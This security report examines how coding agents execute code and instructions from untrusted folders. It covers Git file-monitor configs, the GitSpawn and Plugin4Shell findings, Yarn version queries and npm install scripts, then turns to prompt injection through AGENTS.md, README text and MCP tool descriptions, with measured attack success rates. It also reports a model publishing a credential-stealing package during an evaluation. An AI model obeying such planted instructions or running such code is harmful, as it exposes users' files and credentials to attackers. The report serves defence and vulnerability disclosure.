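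For interactive sessions, ignoring project settings until the user trusts the folder seems the better default, as long as the harness may still read them to show the user what they contain. VS Code similarly disables extensions in restricted mode if their authors haven't declared support for it. With this default, forgetting to classify a setting causes an inconvenience in a new folder, and the user will probably complain about it. Under Anthropic's approach, the same oversight may let a stranger's command run, and an attacker may be the first to notice.

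Both policies cover only the settings that the harness itself reads. Even if Claude Code ignored all of its project settings, it could still run a stranger's command by starting Git, which reads its own settings.

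## Git commands that agents run to learn about a folder

Most coding agents run Git at start-up to find out which branch the user is on and which files have changed. They show the results on the screen or add them to the model's context. In a folder that somebody else prepared, these queries can start a program that person chose, even though the queries themselves don't edit the project.

### How a query can start a program

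Some settings in a repository's own Git configuration file name helper programs, such as one that compares two versions of a file or one that opens a network connection.

One kind of helper speeds up Git in very large projects, where checking every file for changes takes time. Since version 2.16, released in January 2018, a setting can name a program that keeps track of changes, and Git runs this file monitor whenever it needs the list of changed files. Git has no way to check whether the program really monitors files, and the program has the same access to the computer as the user. In *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, the security researcher Justin Steven tested common Git operations and found that many of them started the file monitor, including the status query that editors often run.

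An ordinary clone does not copy the sender's configuration file, so the attack works only if the folder arrives as files with its Git directory included, as birdcount did. Steven observed in 2022 that most people expect to clone a repository rather than unpack one. But some people regularly receive folders. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) gives the example of web agencies, which often take over a client's old site as a folder because the client never had a repository to clone.

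The rule that clones are safe has exceptions. A bare repository has no `.git` directory, so its files look like any others. Someone can hide one in a subfolder of a normal repository, and cloning the normal repository also copies the hidden one, including its configuration. Git uses that configuration when run inside the subfolder. Digital Matters also mentions CVE-2026-55607, a flaw in how Claude Code handled worktrees, which an attacker could exploit only if the victim cloned a hostile repository. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163, in June 2026.

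### The editors' fixes of 2021

Visual Studio Code used to run Git as soon as someone opened a folder, even after Microsoft introduced Workspace Trust, because the editor's built-in Git extension had opted out of it. Git ran while the trust prompt was still on the screen, and the person's answer made no difference. Thomas Chauchefoin and Paul Gerste, researchers at Sonar, reported the flaw (CVE-2021-43891). In version 1.63.1, released in December 2021, Microsoft disabled the Git extension in untrusted folders. This is the simplest form of gating because it disables a whole component, including every query the component would run.

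Steven had found the same flaw but did not report it to Microsoft, which had confirmed that its bounty programme excluded flaws in extensions, even built-in ones that nobody can disable. Microsoft paid Chauchefoin and Gerste a bounty anyway, which they gave to charity.

JetBrains, which makes IntelliJ IDEA, PyCharm and other editors, had the same problem. Several of its editors offered a safe mode that didn't run a project's build scripts but left Git on. According to Steven, version 2021.3.1 fixed this in December 2021 by turning off all version-control features in projects the user hadn't trusted.

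Sonar identifies the JetBrains flaw as CVE-2022-24346, but Steven's number, CVE-2022-24345, is correct. Debian's *CVE-2022-24346* describes an unrelated flaw involving characters that reverse the direction of text. Rapid7's *JetBrains IntelliJ IDEA* (2022) describes CVE-2022-24345 as code running without permission when someone opens a project, in nearly the same words as the security bulletin from JetBrains (2022). The Rapid7 entry also includes the internal ticket number that JetBrains had given Steven. It lists an earlier fixed version, 2021.2.4, possibly because it combines four tickets.

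Steven's advisory came out on 17 March 2022, after both fixes, and showed that many other programs had the flaw. Visual Studio 2019 (a separate Microsoft development tool from VS Code) warned people about projects from the internet, but it ran Git even if they clicked "Cancel". Visual Studio 2022 had a prompt that worked, but Microsoft left it off by default. The makers of the Atom editor reportedly had no plans to fix the flaw in their program.

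Some command-line shells run Git to show the state of the current repository next to the cursor, so moving into a folder could run a program named in that repository's file-monitor setting. A trust prompt would be a poor fit because people change folders constantly. Fish, one such shell, used stripping instead. Version 3.4.0, released in March 2022, still queried Git but overrode the file-monitor setting each time.

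### Git's own safeguards

Some of the vendors Steven contacted replied that Git should fix the problem, because running Git in an untrusted repository ought to be safe. Git's security team regarded the settings as features and had no plans to change them. Steven mostly agreed with the team, but conceded that a fix in Git would be convenient for everyone else. The advisory includes a 2017 message from Git's mailing list explaining why a fix is difficult. Many settings can run commands, so anyone marking the unsafe ones individually would probably miss some, and disabling them by default would break things for many people.

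Git added two safeguards in 2022, both for narrower problems. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) explains that on a shared computer, someone could plant a Git directory in a folder above another person's, and Git would then use the planted configuration. To prevent this, Git now checks who owns a repository before using it. The check doesn't help with a zip archive, because whoever unpacks the archive owns the files.

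The other safeguard deals with hidden bare repositories. Choo (2022), in *Bare repositories in the working tree are a security risk*, brought Steven's findings to the Git mailing list on behalf of a group at Google. That October, Git 2.38.0 added an option to refuse such repositories, but users have to turn it on themselves. The option doesn't stop the attacks on coding agents, though people often recommend it for that purpose. *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, from grith, a company that sells a security monitor for agents, reports a September 2026 test of the option on an ordinary repository that arrived as files. The repository's program still ran, and it stopped only when the tester overrode the file-monitor setting itself.

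A user's personal Git settings don't help much either, because a repository's settings override them, as Digital Matters points out. Turning the file monitor off for the whole account therefore doesn't protect the user from a repository in which an attacker has turned it on. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) recommends this measure, as does the AI-generated advice in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), a catalogue entry for a flaw in Codex. Heaton's other suggestion, to clone from the source instead of accepting an archive, does work.

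### Claude Code stopped one query and kept five

Claude Code had the same flaw that Microsoft had fixed in VS Code four years earlier. Researchers at Sonar logged what Claude Code did before showing the trust prompt and saw it run Git's status query. Version 2.0.34, released on 5 November 2025, delayed that query until the user had accepted the prompt.

In version 2.0.50, the researchers counted five other queries that still ran early. These looked up the repository's online address, the user's email address, whether the folder was a repository, which worktrees it had, and which files had changed in recent commits. The status query had been dangerous because of one well-known setting, and none of the five had such an obvious weakness. Several settings the researchers tried had no effect because of how Claude Code called Git, but they then found a combination that made one of the queries run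 a program from the folder.

Nothing in Sonar's account suggests that Anthropic had planned for the attempts that failed. A developer who later changed one of those queries, perhaps to show more detail, could have unknowingly made a harmless setting dangerous. Version 2.0.71 fixed this problem along with the ones Sonar found in project settings.

Sonar published its account on 30 April 2026. On 26 June, Manifold Security reported that version 2.1.193, released the day before, again ran a program from the folder before the user accepted the trust prompt. According to grith, Anthropic fixed the problem within three days, and the fix was in place by version 2.1.196. It is not clear how the early query came back. paddo read the changelog entries for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every later version up to early September, and found no mention of Git or the trust dialog.

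### GitSpawn: eight findings in seven agents

On 1 September 2026 Manifold published this finding with seven others under the name GitSpawn. In all eight, a repository's Git configuration named a program, and the agent's own Git query started it. The program ran with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), from the security news site The Hacker News, reports that Manifold found the pattern in more agents than it named.

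The table combines details from The Hacker News, paddo and grith. Its last column is current as of the start of September 2026, so users of these agents should check for newer releases.

| Agent | When the program ran | Vendor's response | Status, early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, start-up query | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of one from the same day | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
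| Claude Code, cloud review | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | While Codex collected information about the repository | OpenAI published three CVE records | Fixed in command-line version 0.131.0 and in the desktop app |
| Cursor's command-line agent | During a background query | Cursor closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed; paddo found no advisory |
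| goose | When the user started a code review, before goose contacted the model | The project acknowledged the report and published CVE-2026-72718 | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | No assessment after six attempts at contact | Open in 0.21.0, with CVE-2026-71963 |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Before the user had logged in | Alibaba accepted the report | Open in 0.22.3 |
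| Grok Build (xAI) | At the user's first keystroke | xAI closed the report as a duplicate of one it had already closed as "informative" | Open in 1.0.13 |

Vendors closed five of the eight reports as duplicates, according to paddo. Other researchers, or in one case Anthropic itself, had evidently found the same flaws independently, and attackers could presumably have done so too. A duplicate report also means that the vendor already knew about the flaw. According to grith, xAI and Anthropic each closed a report as a duplicate in July and still had the flaw in their products in September. xAI had earlier given a verdict of "informative", the same verdict Cursor gave to Manifold's worktree report.

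According to Heaton, no source had reported a real attack by 9 September. An attacker has to get a prepared folder to the victim, which limits the attack to chosen targets. But the fake recruiters who sent hostile projects to developers already had a reason to choose targets one at a time, and they could have sent an archive as easily as a link.

The open path in Claude Code belongs to a paid feature that reviews code in the cloud, which Anthropic added in version 2.1.111, after fixing the flaws Sonar had found. Manifold reported the flaw on 15 July but has not named the setting involved. Evidence about later versions is incomplete. paddo tested version 2.1.259 in headless mode and found the start-up path closed, but did not test the cloud review. grith searched the program files of versions 2.1.263, 2.1.265 and 2.1.266 and found text that overrides the file-monitor setting, disables Git's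 own hooks and turns on the safeguard against hidden bare repositories.

grith concludes that Claude Code now applies the file-monitor override every time it calls Git. That may be true, but text in a program file shows only that the override exists, not where the program uses it. It also can't show whether Anthropic has dealt with a setting that Manifold has kept secret. Digital Matters still described one Claude Code path as unresolved later in September.

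### Three CVE records for Codex

OpenAI's three records for Codex appeared on the same day as GitSpawn and credit three unrelated groups of researchers. CVE-2026-19592 covers a flaw in the file monitor of both the command-line tool and the desktop app. OpenAI states that the program ran outside Codex's sandbox without an approval prompt and could read, change or delete the user's files. The flaw affected command-line versions 0.102.0 to 0.130.0.

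OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) covers only the desktop app. When a user opened a workspace, the app automatically checked which files had changed, and a different pair of Git settings could make that check run a program. This happened without a prior trust prompt and without involving the model. OpenAI fixed this in the same desktop releases as the file-monitor flaw. According to paddo, the third record, CVE-2026-19590, concerns the setting that tells Git where to find its hooks.

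The severity scores for these records are misleading. The file-monitor flaw is scored 7.3 out of 10 and the desktop flaw 9.8, although both let an attacker run a program as the user after the user opens a prepared folder. The higher score is for an attack over the network that needs no action by the victim. OpenAI's own description contradicts this. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026), the advisory from the organisers of the hacking contest Pwn2Own, also contradicts it, stating that the target must open a malicious folder. The advisory also shows that OpenAI had known about the flaw since 2 June.

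### Gating and stripping compared

The file-monitor attack would have failed if the agent had waited to run Git until the person trusted the folder, or if it had run any earlier query without the dangerous setting.

Stripping lets the branch name and the list of changed files appear from the start, along with the repository's online address, which might help someone decide whether to trust the folder. It also works where there is nobody to ask, as in headless mode, or where a prompt would be absurd, as in fish. It has a small drawback for users, because overriding the file monitor also disables legitimate monitors. Steven mentions that Dropbox relies on the feature for a very large repository.

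But a developer has to strip the right settings everywhere the program calls Git. The 2017 message predicted that people would miss some, and the three Codex records, each for a different mechanism, support that prediction. The review command in goose, for example, passed Git a single override, according to The Hacker News. That override only affected how file names looked in the output, and every dangerous setting stayed in force.

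Gating doesn't require anyone to know which settings are dangerous. It would have covered all three Codex flaws, and it would have blocked the cloud review path in Claude Code even though the setting is still secret. paddo makes this argument about the Claude Code path. Manifold said the review feature does not strip the setting, which suggests to paddo that Anthropic was removing settings call by call and that a new feature had added a new call.

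The other Claude Code regressions don't fit this argument as well. In version 2.0.34, Anthropic gated only the status query rather than all of Git, so five other queries still ran early. Version 2.0.71 made the risky steps wait for the trust prompt, but by 2.1.193 a query was running before the prompt again, so in that case the gate itself had failed. Stripping the file-monitor setting from the query would have prevented the June attack whether the query ran before or after the prompt.

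A trust check therefore protects future features only if they can't bypass it. Microsoft ensured this by disabling the entire Git extension, which contained the editor's Git queries. An agent could do the equivalent by routing all Git calls through a single function that makes none until the person grants trust. An automated test could also open an untrusted folder and fail if a Git process starts before the person answers the trust prompt. Such a test would have caught the five leftover queries and the June regression, and it doesn't need a list of dangerous settings.

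Gating these commands delays gathering context, but in an interactive session the delay would affect only the display. Claude Code now contacts the model only after the user answers, so the list of changed files isn't needed before then. A harness can usually show the branch name early by reading it as plain text from a file in the Git directory, without starting Git. Listing the changed files without Git is harder, but it can wait until the user answers.

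Gating stops helping once the user agrees to trust the folder. Somebody who has looked through birdcount and liked the code has probably not opened the Git configuration, which most file browsers hide. Gating also doesn't help when an archive is unpacked inside a folder the user already trusts, because no prompt appears. Stripping still works in both cases, so the safer design is to gate Git first and keep stripping the known settings afterwards. Claude Code may be close to this combination. grith found the overrides in September, and by October Anthropic's documentation described Claude Code as postponing Git in unfamiliar folders, at least for the check on who supplied a local settings file.

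A sandbox around Git would limit the damage if both measures failed. In the GitSpawn cases, the agents had sandboxes but started Git outside them, because the query came from the harness, not the model. grith ran a test program through Git under its own monitor, which covers every process an agent starts. The monitor paused the program when it tried to read a decoy key. This was a vendor's demonstration of its own product, but the case for a sandbox doesn't depend on that product, because a query that only has to report a branch name and some changed files doesn't need to use the network or see the user's keys.

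## Code that package managers run while resolving dependencies

A package manager installs the libraries a project depends on. Like Git, it reads configuration from the folder before it answers even a simple query. It also brings in code that the workspace's author didn't write, such as the two libraries in birdcount's manifest and any further libraries they may need, which the sender may never have heard of.

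### From a manifest to installed code

Strictly speaking, resolving dependencies means working out which versions of which libraries to use, but people often use the phrase for everything an install command does, including steps that run code.

| Step | What the package manager does | Who may be able to run code |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Reads its own configuration, partly from the workspace | The workspace's author, if the configuration can name plugins or another copy of the program |
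| Read the manifest | Looks up which libraries the project needs | Nobody if the manifest is plain data; the workspace's author if it is a program |
| Choose versions | Queries a registry, a server that stores published packages, for the available versions and what each one needs in turn | Normally nobody |
| Download | Fetches packages from the registry, from Git repositories or from other addresses | In some cases, the author of a package that comes from Git |
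| Unpack | Writes the files to disk | Nobody, unless the unpacking code has a bug |
| Run install scripts | Runs commands that come with the packages and with the project itself | The workspace's author and the packages' authors |

A manifest, the file that declares a project's dependencies, is data in some languages and a program in others. JavaScript's package.json is data, but Python's older setup.py is a program, so a tool may have to run it to learn what the project needs.

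In February 2026, GitHub, which owns the JavaScript package manager npm, warned that a dependency fetched from Git could include configuration that made npm run a program during the install, even with install scripts switched off (GitHub, 2026). Many people had assumed that switching off install scripts made the download step harmless. npm gained a separate option for refusing Git dependencies.

### A version query that ran the project's code

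Claude Code used to check the version of Yarn, another JavaScript package manager, before the user had answered the trust prompt. This check changes nothing in the project, but it can run the project's code. Newer versions of Yarn load the project's configuration whenever they start, and that configuration can name plugins to load or a particular copy of Yarn to run. Teams specify a copy so that everyone uses the same version. Yarn may therefore have to run a program inside the project to report the correct version.

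The attack ran code from an untrusted folder. Unlike the Git attacks, it didn't require the folder to be sent as files, because an ordinary clone includes the project's Yarn configuration.

Anthropic published two advisories about this. The first, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59828* (2025), dates from 24 September 2025, and the second, for CVE-2025-65099, dates from 19 November. GitLab's wording for the two is nearly identical, but the official MITRE records differ in the Yarn versions they cover. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59828* (2025) covers Yarn 2.0 and later and notes that the flaw did not affect Yarn Classic, the older line, while its record for CVE-2025-65099 covers Yarn 3.0 and later. Both give 1.0.39 as the fixed version of Claude Code. Judging by its number, that release came before 1.0.111, which stopped project-defined MCP servers from starting early, so the November advisory described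 an old fix. It is unclear why one release needed two entries, and neither record describes how Anthropic changed the order.

A version query is only as safe as everything the tool does before it prints the number. A reviewer looking for risky start-up commands in a harness could easily miss this one, since it appears to take no input from the project and prints a single line. To get the same information more safely, a harness can check whether Yarn exists on the disk without starting it, read the project's preferred version as text, or run the query from an empty folder outside the project, where Yarn will find no project configuration.

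### Install scripts become opt-in

For sixteen years npm ran the install scripts of every package it installed. Some packages need these scripts, for example to compile a component for the user's processor, but they are also very useful to attackers. Someone who steals a maintainer's publishing credentials can release a new version of a popular library with a hostile script. Every automated build that installs that version in the next hour runs the script and gives it access to whatever passwords and keys the build holds, even if the project never uses the library.

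pnpm, a rival package manager, blocked dependencies' scripts by default in version 10, in January 2025. Projects that need them keep a list of the packages allowed to run scripts. Bun, a JavaScript toolkit with its own package manager, had a similar default by 2025, but it also ships with a list of popular packages whose scripts run without approval. npm changed last. GitHub (2026) announced the new default in June, and npm 12 followed on 8 July 2026.

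The new rule also covers builds that npm used to start automatically when a package contained a certain kind of build file, even if the package declared no script. The security company Socket had already tracked several waves of attacks that used these builds to evade scanners that checked only declared scripts.

npm 12 puts the question after the download. According to npm's documentation, an install skips the scripts of any package the project hasn't approved and ends with a list of what it skipped. The person can then look at the files and approve or refuse each package. As Socket explains, the install still succeeds unless the user has chosen a strict mode that turns a skipped script into an error. This is a sensible order, and rather like VS Code's since June 2026, in that people can see what they have before they decide about it.

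Aikido, another security company, points out that many legitimate packages use install scripts for compilation and setup and now need approval to run them. *A reminder about the turning off of npm install scripts* advises package authors in the Node-RED community, which builds a visual programming tool, to look for alternatives. Since a skipped script isn't an error by default, a package can also appear to install properly and then fail when a program first needs the missing part. Tools installed for the whole machine, or run once without a project, have no manifest in which npm could record an approval, so they need a separate option.

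pnpm 11, released in April 2026, added a restriction at an earlier step. When choosing versions, it passes over any release less than 24 hours old. A case from Python's public registry, PyPI, suggests how much a day can matter. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, recounts a cybersecurity evaluation in which the isolation failed and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing code that stole credentials. PyPI removed it after roughly an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner. A 24-hour wait on those systems would have kept the package off all 15.

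None of this does much to protect someone who has just opened a stranger's folder. npm records approvals in the project's manifest, so in birdcount the sender would have written the list of packages allowed to run scripts. Claude Code's early MCP flaw similarly let a project approve its own servers. npm 12 also blocks only dependencies' scripts, so the project's own install scripts still run. The new default protects people from a hijacked library in a project they trust. It would give almost no protection to an agent that ran an install before the trust prompt, perhaps to work out which versions birdcount needs.

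Blocking install-time scripts doesn't make a library safe to use. Aikido mentions a credential stealer that ran through the autoloader, which loads a PHP package's code when a program needs it.

### Plugins are dependencies of the agent

Coding agents now have their own packages, called plugins. A plugin can bundle hooks, MCP servers and skills (instructions for the model, sometimes with scripts). OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Anysphere and Vercel published a shared plugin format, Agent Plugins 1.0, on 6 August 2026, according to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026).

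Users install plugins from a marketplace, a catalogue that lists where to fetch each one, often a Git repository. In an August 2026 guide to securing Claude Code plugins, Red Hat (2026) described components that run without a sandbox and with all the user's permissions. It also warned that reinstalling an unpinned plugin fetches whatever its repository holds at that moment. A marketplace can prevent this by pinning the plugin to a version that someone has reviewed. The catalogue records that version's commit hash, an identifier Git computes from the contents, so later installs should fetch only the reviewed code.

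In September 2026, three researchers at the security company AIR showed that pinning a plugin's version didn't work in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, all four agents requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Even if the marketplace had done everything right, whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the request resolve to different code, and the agent would still report a correct install.

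The attacker here controls the plugin but not the workspace or the marketplace. They might be the plugin's author, someone who stole the author's account, or someone who took over an abandoned repository. AIR had earlier counted 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents, that outsiders could hijack by taking over abandoned repositories. The user consented long before the attack, when they installed the plugin. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, as Trent notes, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin with a malicious one without the user doing anything.

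Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent compares the fetched code with the pin and stops if they differ. The agents already had the hash, so the check needs no further information. The vendors' responses varied more than the flaw did. The table combines AIR's account with Digital Matters' checks of vendors' pages on 27 September (*Plugin4Shell*, 2026).

| Agent | Fix | Public record, late September 2026 |
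|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, 16 June | The release notes don't mention it; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0; AIR verified it on 12 August | The changelog has an entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub's documentation described pinned installs as immune to later changes in the repository |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the tool and had moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

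Digital Matters found no CVE entry or vendor advisory. Someone who reads release notes to decide when to update Claude Code would have had no reason to hurry. For Copilot, the flaw removed the protection that the documentation said pins would provide. This may be worse than offering no pins, because a company that had paid for a careful review would have relied on them.

AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and this commercial interest shows in some of its presentation. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, although its own earlier work on hijacked skills described attacks through the same channel. The "millions of agents" in its headline are users who might have been exposed, and an attacker would still have needed control of a plugin they had installed. But AIR is right that the fix belongs in the agent, because the agent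 interprets the pin and so only the agent can check the result. A marketplace can block one variant by restricting which code hosts it accepts, but this excludes hosts that the agents officially support and does not protect Gemini CLI.

### Listing, downloading and executing

An install command combines three acts that call for different kinds of trust.

A harness can list a project's dependencies without trusting anyone if it reads a plain-data manifest as text, because a false manifest can only result in a wrong list. If the harness runs the package manager to get the list, it may execute the workspace's code, as happened with Yarn.

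Downloading dependencies requires trust in the workspace, because its files determine which servers the machine contacts. A stranger who lists their own server's address can learn that somebody has opened the folder, and from which network. Downloading a package requires little trust in its author as long as nothing in the package runs. npm 12 helps prevent package code from running by blocking Git dependencies unless the user allows them, as Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* explains, and JFrog's *npm v12’s Biggest Security Change* describes the same restriction for packages from arbitrary web addresses. Package managers can also compare each download with a hash stored in the project, but if the project came from a stranger, so did the hash, and a match proves only that these are the files the stranger chose.

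Running this code requires trusting both the workspace and the packages. The workspace supplies its own scripts and the approvals for other people's, and each package that runs code adds another author to trust, so a single decision can't cover them all. The developer may rightly trust the sender of birdcount, whom they have known for years, even though an attacker took over one of its two libraries yesterday. The trust prompt covers only the folder, so protection against the compromised library depends on npm's approvals, pnpm's waiting period or a pin that somebody actually checks.

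Coding agents can install dependencies without human intervention at each step, as Monperrus (2026) observes in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, so a person may not make the decision about the library at all. Trent describes an intrusion that the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026, in which an attacker hijacked a live session with a coding assistant and the assistant recommended a poisoned Python package. After someone installed it, the attacker collected credentials and released a worm called Shai-Hulud, which spread through about 100 of the victim's repositories.

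Malware of the same family also writes to the workspace, adding start-up hooks to Claude Code's settings or tasks to VS Code's configuration, so that its code runs again at the next session or when someone next opens the folder. Uninstalling the package doesn't remove these hooks or tasks. A folder the user may have trusted months ago then contains settings written by the package's author.

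## What instruction files and tool descriptions can do by being read

A hostile package can also leave text behind, as NVIDIA demonstrated with Codex. A developer asked the agent to change the greeting in a small program. One of the program's dependencies, which could already run code in the build environment, could overwrite AGENTS.md with its own instructions. AGENTS.md doesn't execute, and opening it in a text editor carries hardly any risk, but when a harness passes it to a model, the text can change which tool calls the model makes next.

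A model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of files as one long text. The harness marks which part is which, but nothing forces the model to follow the marks. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2026 which found that models judge where an instruction came from more by its style and position than by those marks. A model may therefore obey a sentence in a README because it sounds like an order from the developer.

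### How workspace text reaches the model

Instruction files reach the model most directly, because the harness loads them automatically. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, as of June 2026, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md from the starting folder and every folder above it. It loads instruction files from a subfolder when the model first reads something there. One file can import others, and the first time a project imports files from outside the project, Claude Code lists them and asks the user for approval. The text arrives as a user message directly after the system prompt, according to Anthropic's glossary.

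OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* (as of May 2026) says that Codex reads AGENTS.md "before doing any work". Codex starts with the user's personal file, then adds at most one file per folder from the top of the repository down to the current folder. Both tools place the project's text after the user's own, and OpenAI states that later guidance overrides earlier guidance. This order suits a team whose project has special rules, but it also means that instructions in a stranger's folder can override the user's own.

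Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context that the model may fail to follow, and recommends settings or hooks for anything that must not happen. That warning is meant for the file's owner, but for someone opening a stranger's folder, it also means that no fixed rule limits what instructions the file may contain.

Other text enters the prompt automatically. Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that three of the eight agents they studied always included a directory listing, so a file's name could carry an injection even if nobody opened the file. Three agents also included whatever file the user was viewing. The requests that Claude Code once sent before the trust prompt seem to have contained file names and commit messages, and in a stranger's repository, the stranger wrote those.

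Projects can also include skills, which an agent loads when it judges them relevant. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that prompt injection is harder to deal with in skill files than in ordinary documents, because a skill file is all instructions, with no separate data.

Day and colleagues propose that the harness scan AGENTS.md and flag or remove anything that orders an action, but this fix has the same difficulty. Ordinary instruction files are full of such orders. For example, OpenAI's sample includes an instruction to run a style check before opening a pull request. A scanner would have to determine which commands are reasonable for the project, with little more information about it than the model has.

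### Which agents hold instruction files back

Seven of the eight agents in Lee and colleagues' 2025 study loaded rule files without notice, but the study doesn't name the agents, so outsiders can't check what they do today. The table uses later documentation from the vendors, including OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* and a page by Snowflake, a data company that makes the coding agent CoCo Desktop.

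| Agent | Date of the documentation | In a folder the user has not trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Bob (IBM) | August 2026 | Does not read AGENTS.md or the project's rules, but the user can still work with the agent |
| CoCo Desktop (Snowflake) | Undated; feature in preview | Disables prompt files and, in the editor view, blocks chat |
| Codex (OpenAI) | May 2026 | Ignores the project's settings, hooks and rules; the list of ignored items does not include AGENTS.md |
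| Claude Code (Anthropic) | October 2026 | Delays several project settings; the list of delayed items does not include CLAUDE.md |

Gemini CLI also limits automatic loading of such files in an untrusted folder, according to Google (August 2026).

The omission hardly matters for Claude Code's interactive sessions, because the model receives nothing until the user answers the trust prompt. If the user says yes, the file loads as part of what they agreed to.

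It could matter more for Codex. If a user works in a project marked as untrusted and AGENTS.md still loads, Codex ignores a stranger's settings but still reads the stranger's instructions. But this may not happen often. The security company PromptArmor reported in an undated notice, *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files*, that people starting Codex in a new folder had to accept a dialog or quit. The dialog warned about prompt injection, but accepting it also loaded the project's configuration, which could run code immediately. Someone might reasonably let a model read a stranger's text but refuse to run a stranger's program, and the dialog didn't offer that choice. According to PromptArmor, the response to its report was that users were already accepting the risk and that Codex was working as intended.

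An agent running unattended may act on the instruction file before anything else. Waizman (2026), writing for the company Backslash Security, found that Codex in its non-interactive mode carried out instructions planted in AGENTS.md before turning to the user's request.

### Two experiments on poisoned workspaces

Two studies from August 2026 measured how often attacks through a poisoned workspace succeed. Both tested agents working in folders the user had already accepted, so their results apply to the period before that decision only by inference.

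Day and colleagues took 100 open-source repositories in ten programming languages and planted a short instruction in each README for the agent to run a script. The script only printed two markers. The agent was OpenCode, an open-source harness, running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. It could run commands without asking for permission. In every session the researchers asked it to explain what the codebase did and how it was organised, as someone might before deciding whether to trust a folder.

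The success rate is how often the agent opened the README multiplied by how often it ran the script after opening it. The rate of opening the README hardly varied over 1,261 sessions, but how often the agent then ran the script depended on how the repository was built.

| Repositories | Opened the README | Then ran the script | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least modular | 92.1% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
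| Middle group | 90.1% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| Most modular | 86.0% | 30.6% | 26.5% |

In this study, a modular codebase is one divided into many interacting parts. Day and colleagues recommend modular code partly as a defence. That seems premature, because they compared different repositories rather than rearranging the same one, so other differences between simple and complex projects may explain some of the gap. The advice also doesn't help someone who opens a folder that an attacker arranged.

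The researchers also tested a protective AGENTS.md that forbade running scripts found in the repository. On ten of the repositories, with 1,000 sessions per condition, it cut the success rate of the README attack from 25.7% to 10.2%. This is encouraging for teams, but it also shows how much an automatically loaded file influences the agent, and in a stranger's folder that file is written by the stranger. Users could put a similar rule in their personal instruction file, though the study didn't test that. Day and colleagues consider the rule a soft defence because an attacker can reword the planted text.

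All these percentages depend on small details. In another test on the same ten repositories, planted text near the top of the README succeeded in fewer than 10% of sessions. A plain order at the end of the file worked in 2% of the sessions that opened the file, but one made to resemble the model's own message format worked in 20%. The figures are better for comparing conditions within one test than for estimating how often a real attack would work.

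In the second study, *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested hostile code rather than text written to persuade the model. They hid the code in the build and test files of 20 real repositories to create a benchmark called CIPR. They then ran Codex 1,920 times with GPT-5.4, varying the task, the wording of the request and any extra rules. An attack succeeded if a secret they had placed in the test environment reached a mock server.

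When the user asked the agent to run the tests, 45.5% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 24.9% for setting up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. The researchers suggest that an agent fixing a bug inspects code more selectively and is less likely to run the poisoned file. Running the tests also had the highest success rate in smaller comparisons with other combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents raised the fewest warnings during that task.

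Extra security rules made Codex warn users more often, but they didn't significantly reduce successful attacks. Often the warning came after the code had run. In Day and colleagues' study, a written rule did help, perhaps because the model could recognise the forbidden action before taking it, whereas an agent that runs a test file may not yet have noticed what is in it.

An agent may have different tools before and after the trust prompt, but the model is the same. So an agent that can read but can't run anything would probably still open the README about nine times in ten. It couldn't run the script or the poisoned tests, even if the model tried. Newer models may also resist planted text better than gpt-oss-120b, which was a year old when the study appeared.

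### Tool descriptions arrive before any tool runs

When a harness connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns a description of each tool, and the harness adds these descriptions to the model's context so that the model can request the tools. *MCP*, a 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that Claude Desktop does this every time it starts and puts the descriptions in the system prompt, where the most authoritative instructions normally go.

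Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) showed that a hostile server can influence a model even if nobody uses the server's tools. The security company wrote a tool description containing instructions about commands the model might run through other tools. The applications and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed those instructions. Trail of Bits called the technique line jumping because the attack reaches the model before the checks that apply when a tool is used.

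The checkpoint was MCP's consent rule. As Trail of Bits described it in April 2025, a user must explicitly agree before the model invokes a tool. But a tool's description can influence the model as soon as the model reads it, before there is a call to approve. According to Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Line-Jumping Attack?*, an undated explainer from a training company, the specification doesn't say whether a client should ask for approval before or after the model reads the descriptions, so clients differ. In Lee and colleagues' study, all eight agents passed an installed server's descriptions to the model without notifying the user or requiring any further step.

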